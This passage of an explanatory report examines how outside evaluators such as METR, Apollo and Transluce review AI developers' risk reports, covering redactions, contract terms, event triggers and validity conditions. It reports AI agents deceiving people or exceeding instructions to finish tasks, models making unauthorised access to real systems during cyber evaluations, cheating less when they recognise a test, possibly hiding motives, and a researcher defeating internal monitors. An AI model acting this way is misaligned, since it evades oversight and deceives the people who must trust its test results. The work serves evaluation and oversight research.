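| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of researchers | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings; main readers are OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. METR published its Anthropic assessment on 5 November, a week after the work ended, so any delay in that case was short.

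Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four areas of work, which OpenAI has turned into claims for Apollo to check. Two of these claims are that training did not give models an incentive to subvert control, and that models have not tried to subvert it during internal use. This is a good way to set the scope because readers can see which claims Apollo tested and which it couldn't.

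Apollo's terms are stricter about conversations. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps misunderstandings out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that an evaluator may be able to get only by talking to staff.

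The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction on Transluce. Transluce will test at least one such model, and Apollo has argued that these are the models outsiders most need to examine. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but not to the public. Goodfire's project is closer to consultancy, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work for OpenAI. It shouldn't count as an independent evaluation unless Goodfire publishes conclusions that outsiders can use.

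These terms are still better than those OpenAI described a year earlier. Its 2025 contracts required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything, and treated both the results from unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential. In 2026, Apollo could publish the conditions of its work, and Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to the two restrictions.

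### The loyalty objection

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may come to see its problems as the staff do. Even an honest evaluator may then give a friendly engineer the benefit of the doubt, or let a small complaint go to keep goodwill for a larger one.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and the company can take away any authority METR has there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR's position also differs from that of bank supervisors, because a bank can't ask its government supervisors to leave.

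There is some direct evidence that relationships matter. METR acknowledged that its working relationships with the companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* pilot affected which redactions it contested. METR deserves credit for saying so, but small concessions like these are what we would expect if the objection is right, and they happened before anyone had moved into a developer's office.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) replies in part that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but this does not address friendship. METR's conduct is a better reply. In November it wrote that Anthropic's models may already have crossed an early warning threshold, and it said at the top of its main report that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. A team that had become loyal to Anthropic would probably have been gentler.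 But these reports came after less than three months of work, which is too little time for loyalty to develop.

### Is redaction a safety decision or a commercial one?

Anthropic redacted the METR report on the grounds that the evidence could speed up other developers. That is a safety reason if faster progress is dangerous, but a company that only wanted to keep its methods from competitors could say the same thing. Outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular redaction.

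The House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could be useful to other developers. The company would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. His frankness is welcome, but the refusal leaves elected representatives no better able to check the work than other readers.

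Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that readers can't rely on an AI evaluator's private judgement as much as investors rely on an auditor's opinion. Investors don't need to see a company's ledgers because accountants largely agree on how to examine them, but researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Cotra thinks the field can't develop safety standards without published evidence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to an EconoTimes report citing TechCrunch. Other researchers can't repeat an analysis when the developer has removed the data.

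The companies' best argument for limiting what evaluators publish is that evaluators would see less if everything they saw might become public. Anthropic says some of its information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this material to evaluators and lets them publish their evidence and reasoning where possible. METR can also reveal that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least tell where evidence was withheld.

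This argument justifies keeping some evidence from the public, but it doesn't show that the developer should make the final decision about what to withhold. A recipe for a pathogen should stay secret no matter who asks for it. But an outsider who had seen data on the growth of a company's research staff could judge whether publishing it would do any harm beyond helping a competitor.

### Contract terms that would settle the matter

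Most of the dispute is about who decides, which a contract can settle. Several published arrangements include one or two of these terms, but none includes all of them.

- The parties list the claims under review and the promised access before work starts. The evaluator may publish every request that the developer refuses, as Transluce will.
- The developer may redact only information in named categories, such as attack methods, personal data and trade secrets, and gives a written reason each time. It can't redact a conclusion.
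- If they disagree, a third person decides within ten business days. Both sides choose this person in advance, and the person works for neither of them and can see the unredacted text.
- The evaluator may say how many redactions there were, in which categories, and whether a conclusion depends on them.
- The developer can delay publication by no more than 30 days, or 90 if it needs to fix a security weakness that the report would reveal. After that, the evaluator can publish without permission.
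- A regulator or a second evaluator receives the full report. Brundage and colleagues already suggest giving unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators.
- Commercial redactions expire. One of OpenAI's 2025 contracts ended confidentiality after two years for anything that wasn't a trade secret, and one year may be enough in a field that changes this fast.
- The evaluator replaces some of its on-site staff each year, and someone who has never worked on site approves the final report.
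- The developer can end access early only for a security breach or a serious breach of contract, and the evaluator may publish the reason.

The third-person rule would have helped most in Anthropic's case. An arbitrator who had seen the evidence could have told the committee, without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors, whether the redactions were as narrow as they could be. The rules on staff and early termination would reduce the loyalty problem but not remove it, because an evaluator may still want the developer to renew the contract.

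Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The terms above deal mainly with access and publication. To give the findings more influence, the contract could also require the developer's board to answer each serious finding in writing before the company trains or releases its next model.

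## How an evaluator reviews a risk report

A reviewer starts from the developer's argument and looks for places where it could fail. Anthropic's legislative proposal would have evaluators say whether the information is adequate, whether the analysis is rigorous, whether the redactions are justified, and whether they disagree with any key claim. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already covered all four points. It is a good example to follow from start to finish because METR published its grades, objections and much of its procedure.

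In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. They describe the work as practice for duties the company might later have under its own safety policy. METR began reviewing the report on 20 August 2025 and published its review on 28 October.

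### From claims to evidence

An evaluator first turns the report into a list of claims. METR graded 16 claims. Three were conclusions: that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, that the same was true of sufficiently similar models, and that Opus 4.1 was similar enough. Nine more were that a particular route to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of later models, added little risk, with one claim per route. Another was that low risk on these nine routes meant low risk overall. The last three were that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

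A reviewer can easily overlook the claim that the list of nine routes is complete, because a developer may only imply it. If the list omits a tenth route, the overall conclusion could be false even if every claim about the nine is true. Anthropic made completeness a separate numbered claim in its August 2026 report, so a reviewer can dispute it directly.

The reviewer then traces each claim to its evidence and notes who produced the evidence, who can check it, and how it would look if the claim were false. This last question exposes evidence that has little to do with the claim. Anthropic cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 into misbehaving as a sign that it was unreliable at complex tasks. METR thought this was barely evidence, because a model can be easy to trick and still very capable. Anthropic also cited trials in which auditors found flaws that researchers had trained into a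 model. Those flaws were so common and easy to trigger that METR was not surprised the auditors found them. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic would catch a rare or subtle flaw.

METR also asked for evidence that the report did not contain. It read a draft review by Anthropic's stress-testing team. An internal review like this is worth requesting in any evaluation because it shows which objections the company has already heard. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny, with a short explanation for each. Two of the assumptions were that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide a dangerous capability, and that METR had enough access to get performance from the model close to the best anyone at the company had seen.

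### Testing the claims that carry the most weight

The reviewer can find these claims by supposing that each claim in turn is false and asking whether the conclusion still holds. METR complained that Anthropic had not made clear which evidence was critical in this sense. The claim about unreliability probably mattered most, because a model that cannot carry out a complicated plan is much less dangerous even if its goals are bad. METR accepted this claim but noted that Opus 4 might have been reliable at some hour-long software tasks with a very expensive setup, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts. METR thought this was still far below the ability needed for sabotage.

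Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about whether the model could hide a motive. Anthropic argued that the model would have to plan its deception without writing anything down, and that its limited abilities made this very unlikely. METR replied that hiding a motive might not require a plan. Training could teach a model never to mention certain goals, much as a person can avoid a subject out of habit. This would be more likely if Anthropic had penalised the model during training for what it wrote in its reasoning.

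Anthropic first answered on the checklist that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This was probably the most useful result of the review.

METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, and reserved "critical" for those likely to change the report's key conclusion. An earlier draft of the review contained 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version had nine minor, three significant and no critical issues. METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims and mostly agreed with the other two, on concealment and dangerous goals.

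A reviewer should also check whether the pieces of evidence are separate. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic gave four arguments that its models were very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment. They drew on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately bad training, how it had trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment.

Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% chance of such misalignment and thinks each of the four arguments halves the odds. If the arguments are independent, the chance falls to about 1.5%. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption and together count as only one, it is still 11%. Arguments could share a flaw if, for example, models recognise tests. The current model could then distort its test results, and earlier models could have distorted the experience Anthropic relies on.

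### Judging the redactions

Anthropic gave METR the report both with and without its planned redactions. It asked METR to comment publicly on what kind of material Anthropic had removed and how much, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's substantive disagreements.

The redactions were small and covered details of training, differences between model generations and the state of internal research. Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. METR agreed that publishing the redacted material could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse a model.

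METR asked for more on Anthropic's claim that there was no dramatic jump in ability between an earlier model and Opus 4. Anthropic had based this claim partly on an estimate of effective compute, the computing power needed to get the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. In response, Anthropic told readers that it had shared the estimate with METR but kept the figure private. Readers could then see that the claim depended partly on evidence they could not see. METR had not been able to verify the figure directly.

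A reviewer can test whether redactions matter by giving a capable colleague only the public version. If the colleague reaches a different conclusion from the team that read the unredacted version, the redactions matter, however few words they cover.

### Forming a separate estimate

A weak argument can still have a true conclusion, so the reviewer needs a separate estimate of the risk. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's section on automated research is a good model because it gave one answer based on Anthropic's evidence alone and another based on everything METR knew. A reviewer should give both answers even when they match.

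An evaluator should ideally write down a rough estimate of the risk before reading the developer's conclusion, because people tend to stay close to a figure they have already seen. It can then revise the estimate openly as the evidence comes in. An evaluator that has never tested the model could run a few tests of its own or, if the model has been released, look at how it has behaved in public use. If it can do neither, it should say that it has reviewed the argument and has no separate estimate.

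### Corrections and publication

The developer should see a draft of the review so that it can correct factual errors and point out confidential material, but the reviewer should decide what to change. In 2025, Anthropic checked METR's review under a nondisclosure agreement and made no changes.

A developer can also rewrite its report to answer the review. If the reviewer then publishes only its opinion of the new text, the developer gets credit for a clean report and readers never learn what was wrong with the old one. METR's 2025 review covered only the last version METR received, so readers learned how many problems an earlier draft had raised but got no full list. METR (2026) improved on this in March 2026 by publishing separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how they differed. It did the same in May and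 recommended the review written before Anthropic made changes.

The published review should begin by stating its scope, the version under review and how much control the developer had over the text. METR's recent reviews open by stating whether the developer could redact them and whether it did.

### METR's assessments in 2026

METR used different parts of this procedure in its later work, depending on the question and the access it had. The dates in the table are publication dates.

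| Work | Scope | What METR worked from |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Rogue AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, 16 February to 16 March | Each company's most capable internal models, with their full reasoning, and private information on use and monitoring |
| Review of Anthropic's August report, 20 October | The section "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" | The internal version of the report |
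| Review of Anthropic's August report, 5 November | The section "Risks from automated R&D", for the models of 15 July | The private report and extensive other data |
| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November | How fast Anthropic was improving its models in October, and how much was due to AI | Benchmark scores, training data and staff interviews |

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR built its own case instead of reviewing a company's. It asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", working on their own without anyone's approval or knowledge. METR split this question into means, motive and opportunity.

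To assess the agents' means, METR ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that, when progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

METR looked for evidence of motive in incidents it collected from published reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or appear to finish, the work. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

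The models' opportunity to misbehave depended on the companies' monitoring. A METR researcher had spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and could defeat the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. The most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR thought current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. METR checked the companies' claim about this need for written reasoning by testing how well the models did without it on four benchmarks.

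METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. For instance, the agents could not hide a large deployment from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

The four companies could not veto this report, but they chose which private information about themselves METR could disclose, and their comments on a late draft led to minor edits. METR also let any company leave the pilot silently before approving those disclosures, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company left after seeing an unfavourable result. METR admitted that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. These choices probably made the pilot possible, but they also make the report a poor guide to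 which company is safest. In later rounds, METR could make any withdrawal visible by publishing the list of participants at the start.

### The two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report

METR's *Updates* lists reviews of the misalignment and automated research sections of Anthropic's August report, but no reviews of the other sections. METR's agreement on those two sections therefore doesn't extend to the rest of the report.

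Jurkovic and colleagues had only the developer's own account when they reviewed the misalignment section in October. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the result in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. A reviewer with so little access can find gaps in an argument but can't tell whether the developer has described its monitoring or incidents accurately.

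According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk because of recent incidents during cyber security evaluations, but wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". If they did, the section's arguments no longer matched its official rating, an unusual weakness that a reviewer could find from the text alone. Anthropic was right to allow for uncertainty, but a reviewer should ask which of the numbered claims the incidents weakened. If they weakened none, the report does not explain the higher rating.

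Anthropic also had its model Mythos 5 review the risk assessment, with access to internal messages, documents and code. This could be an easy way to find contradictions, which people can then check. The model's approval is much weaker evidence, because Mythos 5 was one of the models being assessed.

In its November review of the section on automated research, METR accepted that the risk was low but suspected that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold. Both can be true because a developer sets such a threshold below the level at which it expects serious danger. METR probably would not have suspected the crossing without the more detailed figures in the private version of the report.

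### The assessment of research acceleration

The November assessment was closer to an investigation than a review. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

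METR also got a figure of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny. It said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Most of the team estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice the historical rate, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

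In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight. People can prepare an experiment in an hour and still wait days for a training run, so large gains in individual speed may produce much smaller gains in the models.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In the same reply, he defended the redactions and did not dispute the central estimate.

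The process had two problems. First, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, and METR had not yet reached any conclusion on it. Second, a member of the METR team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. That was a reasonable response, but keeping the person off the project would have been better.

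METR's wording restricted the result to well-specified tasks. AP (2026) left out that restriction and reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A reviewer can make such omissions less likely by writing a one-sentence summary that includes the most important limit.

### When the reviewer has to take the developer's word

In every case here, METR had to accept some statements that it could not check. For the 2025 review, it tried to test Anthropic's checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately, but METR interviewed only one employee before publication. The interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies, which is reassuring but weak evidence. METR conceded at the time that its methods would not be robust against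 a developer trying to game the review.

Honest mistakes are probably more common than lies, and asking for the original records can expose both. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet during cyber evaluations, and had disclosed three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems. Before METR had analysed anything, staff gathering the transcripts it had requested found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

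Even on a modest budget, a reviewer can check any important statement by asking for a list of all the underlying records, choosing some at random and comparing them with what the company said. If 5% of the records contradict the statement, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer must choose the sample itself. It should also compare the list with another source, such as billing records, because a sample can't reveal records missing from the list.

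A reviewer should also repeat the original test before describing a weakness as fixed. In a separate exercise at OpenAI, published in October, a METR employee and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not verified this. If nobody can check a statement, the report should attribute it to the company and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. A named officer should also sign the statement, so that someone is responsible for its accuracy.

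### When readers cannot see the evidence

Redactions are most harmful when experts could reasonably interpret the same evidence differently. METR wrote that much of the redacted material in its acceleration assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Another expert might have reached a different figure from the same data.

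Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that published evidence also lets outsiders judge the evaluators. If a team investigates inside a company and publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did good work. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence about loss of control, because companies' current claims are often too vague to verify. However, even in the Hugging Face investigation, METR explained its methods but didn't publish its prompts or code.

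A reviewer that can't publish all the evidence can give one estimate based on the public evidence and another based on all of it, so that readers see how much the unpublished material changed the result. In the acceleration assessment, readers can compare the benchmark figure of 1.9 with METR's overall judgement of about two. They have much less information for judging the estimate that AI caused 80% of the increase, because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence METR used to weigh the possible causes.

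A second evaluator can also read the full evidence and write its own conclusion before seeing the first evaluator's. A large disagreement would give readers a reason not to rely on either conclusion, though this method doesn't help them check the reasoning themselves.

### When a model recognises the test or the tester

A model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested may behave differently in real use. METR raised this as a significant issue in 2025, arguing that Opus 4 might learn to recognise tests without mentioning them in its reasoning. A year later, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its own report that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

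A model's answers can also depend on who is asking. Transluce found in August 2026 that Claude becomes less confident when it recognises the user as an alignment researcher, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *面对齐研究者，Claude会心虚* (2026). This is a problem for evaluators, who are often alignment researchers and may not get the answers an ordinary customer would. The finding concerns confidence, so it isn't evidence that Claude hides dangerous behaviour from researchers.

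Telling a model that it is being tested can change how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used only one task, but a fall of 27 percentage points is large enough to reverse a reviewer's conclusion. The rate in ordinary use could also be above 34%, because the model may sometimes have suspected a test even without the sentence.

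Anthropic has measured how often recognising a test affects its models' choices, but the size of the effect is less clear. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, a judge found signs in the model's internal activity that it had recognised a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A reviewer should ask for this information, because a model that becomes slightly more polite in a test is much less worrying than one that stops cheating.

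The most direct remedy is to run each important test twice, with and without clues that it is a test, and publish both results. To check for the effect Transluce found, the reviewer can also send the same questions from accounts that appear to belong to ordinary customers, programmers and alignment researchers. A reviewer with deeper access can suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test and see whether its behaviour gets worse.

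Records of real use help check all these tests. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave and relied more on actual incidents. Such records contain only the misbehaviour that someone noticed, so a reviewer needs to know how good the monitoring was. If a model behaves much better in obvious tests than in disguised ones, the reviewer shouldn't count its good behaviour as evidence of low risk. In that case, the reviewer should ask whether the developer's safeguards would hold even if the model tried to cause harm.

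## When to evaluate: releases, incidents and risk reports

An evaluation can only influence decisions the developer hasn't made yet. A serious flaw found before a release may delay the launch, but three months later the same finding may change only the wording of the next risk report. But later evaluations have better evidence, because people have used the model by then. The client should choose which decision it wants to influence before it sets a date.

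### What an evaluation can still change

| Timing | Decision still open | Evidence by then | Pressure on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before internal use | Which staff and AI agents may use the model, and under what monitoring | Tests of an unfinished model; experience with earlier ones | Researchers want the new tool, and the model may change during the test |
| Before public release | Launch date, safeguards, who gets access | Tests of a nearly final model; some internal use | The launch date |
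| With the risk report | What the developer claims about its overall risk | The full written argument; months of use | The developer wants to publish and may rewrite the text during the review |
| After the risk report | The next report; limits on models already in use | All of this, plus more public use | Less hurry, but the developer has publicly committed to its conclusion |

For loss of control, the decision about internal use matters most. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the unreleased Model 2 was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and by August Anthropic's staff were using it to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. An evaluator who waited for its release would have missed this internal use. Anthropic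 has its own review process for models about to enter internal use. An outsider can review a model at that stage only if the company tells them it exists, which is a good reason to have embedded evaluators.

To assess the risk of misuse by the public, the evaluator should test just before release. The Frontier Model Forum prefers tests on models that are ready for deployment or already deployed, because an earlier version may have quirks that users will never encounter. It also notes that a review of the test design is most useful early, while the developer can still change it. An evaluator can do both by reviewing the test design weeks ahead and testing the nearly final model in the last days before launch.

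In 2025, Bowman and colleagues released Anthropic's pilot sabotage report together with METR's review, so readers got the company's conclusion and an outside opinion at the same time. The disadvantage was the delay, since the report came out on 28 October but described models deployed as of the summer.

Waiting can give an evaluator more evidence. Much of what persuaded METR in its May 2026 review of the February risk report appeared only after Claude Opus 4.6 was released. On the day of release, METR would probably have had to disagree with the report or give no conclusion. But the public was exposed to whatever risk there was during the months of use that reassured METR. Waiting is reasonable for a risk that builds slowly, but much less so for one where a single early user could do enormous harm.

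### Writing an event trigger

An event trigger is a change that makes a new evaluation due. Anthropic's proposal for legislation includes wording for two such triggers, although it uses them to require a system card, not an outside evaluation. A developer would publish a card when it deploys a model for general access that is "materially more capable" than any covered model it has deployed before, or that has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of comparable or greater capability. The developer would also report a critical safety incident to the government within 15 days of discovering it. A new internal use would not trigger a system card or an incident report, though the next six-monthly risk report might cover it.

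The word "materially" is hard to apply. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditors have thresholds for what is material, while AI auditors have not agreed on how large a change should require a new evaluation. Until AI auditors agree, the parties can set thresholds in their contract. The wording and numbers below are only illustrative.

| Event | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| More capable model | A model scores at least 10% higher than the last model the evaluator examined, on any agreed test |
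| Weaker safeguards | The developer switches off or narrows a filter or monitor that an earlier finding relied on, or exempts anyone from it |
| Serious incident | A model takes an unauthorised action on a real system, during use or testing, whether or not it does harm |
| New internal use | A model gets permission to change training code, approve other models' work or run for more than 24 hours without human review |

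The developer would tell the evaluator about any such event within two business days. The evaluator would then have five days to decide whether to do a full review, a short one or none. The evaluator should make this decision because a developer has a reason to call its own changes immaterial. Brundage and colleagues want companies to warn auditors of changes in advance, but caution auditors against overreacting. An evaluator that demanded a full review of every adjustment would soon have no time for the important ones.

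### How developers miss or avoid triggers

Suppose a model counts as materially more capable if it scores at least 10% higher than the developer's previous model. If the developer releases six updates, each scoring 6% higher than the last, none requires an evaluation, even though the sixth scores about 42% higher than the original. If the trigger instead compares each update with the last model an outsider evaluated, the second update scores 12% higher and requires a new evaluation. Anthropic's wording has this weakness because each small update, once deployed, becomes one of the models against which the next is compared.

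The developer may also be unable to measure the improvement. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models already score close to the maximum. If the old model scored 96%, no successor can score 10% higher, however capable it is. The contract should therefore let the evaluator replace a saturated test, and should treat a model as materially more capable if no remaining test can show otherwise.

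A weaker safeguard can go unnoticed for months. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters, and according to ai.rud.is, the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier. Anthropic's proposed trigger would not have applied even if someone had noticed, because it covers models deployed for general access, and work by contractors isn't general access. Since nobody can report a change they don't know about, a trigger for weaker safeguards needs an automatic check that each filter is running for every group of users.

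The same is true of incidents. Anthropic found the fourth cyber incident only in August 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR. The incident dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. By August, METR had published reviews of two company reports that covered Opus 4.6. Under a rule that allows 15 days from discovery, Anthropic could have reported this incident at least six months after it happened and still complied.

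A narrow definition of "incident" can exclude publicly known cases. Anthropic's proposal covers stolen or maliciously altered models, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and certain kinds of deception against the developer. The three cyber incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 probably don't fit any of these, since the models broke into other organisations' systems but apparently injured no one. Yet Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk because of recent cyber incidents. An incident serious enough to change a company's own risk rating should also require an outside evaluation.

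New internal uses are the easiest to miss because they may involve no new model. A team might let an approved coding agent merge its own changes on Fridays, then every day, then in the repository that holds the training code. No single decision is large enough to prompt anyone to call the evaluator. It helps to base the trigger for a new evaluation on the agent's permissions, which a computer can log, rather than on a description of its work.

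### One model at a time, or the whole company

METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report*, the pilot at four companies, to be repeated periodically, regardless of model releases. METR considers this much more promising for misalignment risk than assessing a single model at public release. It also says its broad analysis and access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

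One reason for this choice is that a misaligned agent inside a company is dangerous whether or not customers can buy it. Another is that several models may share the same monitoring, staff and security, and an evaluator who looks at only one model may overlook a weakness they all share. Without a launch date to meet, the evaluator also has more freedom to follow up on surprising answers. But a company that knows the evaluation dates in advance can be unusually careful for a month, so the evaluator should also ask for records from the months before.

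Evaluations of single models are better suited to misuse, because the risk can change the day outsiders get access. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, a few weeks after METR's window closed. SiliconANGLE describes it as the first model able to find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities automatically. METR may have seen an early version, but it was examining whether AI agents could go rogue inside the company. Anthropic could not use those findings to decide which customers should get a model with that skill, or with which filters.

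A release also gives the evaluator a clear subject, because the model and its safeguards are nearly fixed by then. If the developer plans to let people download the model, evaluation before release is the last chance to find a problem before people have copies that nobody can recall.

METR does both kinds of work. Its publications include pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Brundage and colleagues propose a schedule that combines the two, based on how quickly each subject changes. An evaluator would examine governance, safety culture and security in depth once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would each prompt a separate review, and software would continuously check a model's behaviour and settings for unexpected changes. This division is sensible, provided that one lead evaluator sees all the results. Otherwise,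 the person who reviews the company's governance may not hear about a monitor that failed between reviews.

### Validity conditions

A validity condition is a fact that must remain true for a finding to hold. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to specify its conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people access the model. If a condition stops being true, the finding would be downgraded automatically until someone reviews it.

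For example, an evaluator might write:

> We found that Model B gives little help to someone making a biological weapon. This finding covers version 2.1 with filter set 14 active for all users, including contractors and staff. It does not cover customers who can retrain the model. It lapses if any of these facts changes.

Each claim in a report should have its own conditions for when it lapses. If the developer replaces filter set 14, the finding on biological weapons lapses, but the finding on how staff report incidents can remain valid. A single list of conditions for the whole report would either make it lapse too often or be too vague to ever make it lapse.

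Other industries already require organisations to respond to changes after they are certified or approved. Organisations with an information security certificate must maintain their controls and correct weaknesses as conditions change. In aviation, an organisation must apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. Brundage and colleagues expect this to be harder in AI, because developers may update models far more often and the effects may be subtle or gradual.

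Conditions can also extend a finding to later models. According to METR (2025), Anthropic argued in its 2025 pilot report that its conclusion applied to future models within a specified scope. This saves work when a new model barely differs from the old one. But if the developer decides what falls within the scope, it can keep applying one finding through a long series of small updates, so the evaluator should confirm each extension in writing.

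A condition behind a report's verdict may be false from the start. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing that filters had been missing. If the February report had stated that filters were active on all traffic, including contractors' work, an evaluator could have checked that specific claim in the logs.

Findings should appear on a web page that shows whether each is current, under review or lapsed, since a reader can't tell from an old PDF. Each finding should have an expiry date as well as conditions, because it can become unreliable even while all its conditions hold, for instance when attackers invent a new way past an unchanged filter. Cotra argues that nobody can confidently put a limit on loss-of-control risk even for some months ahead, because AI might suddenly start to improve itself much faster.

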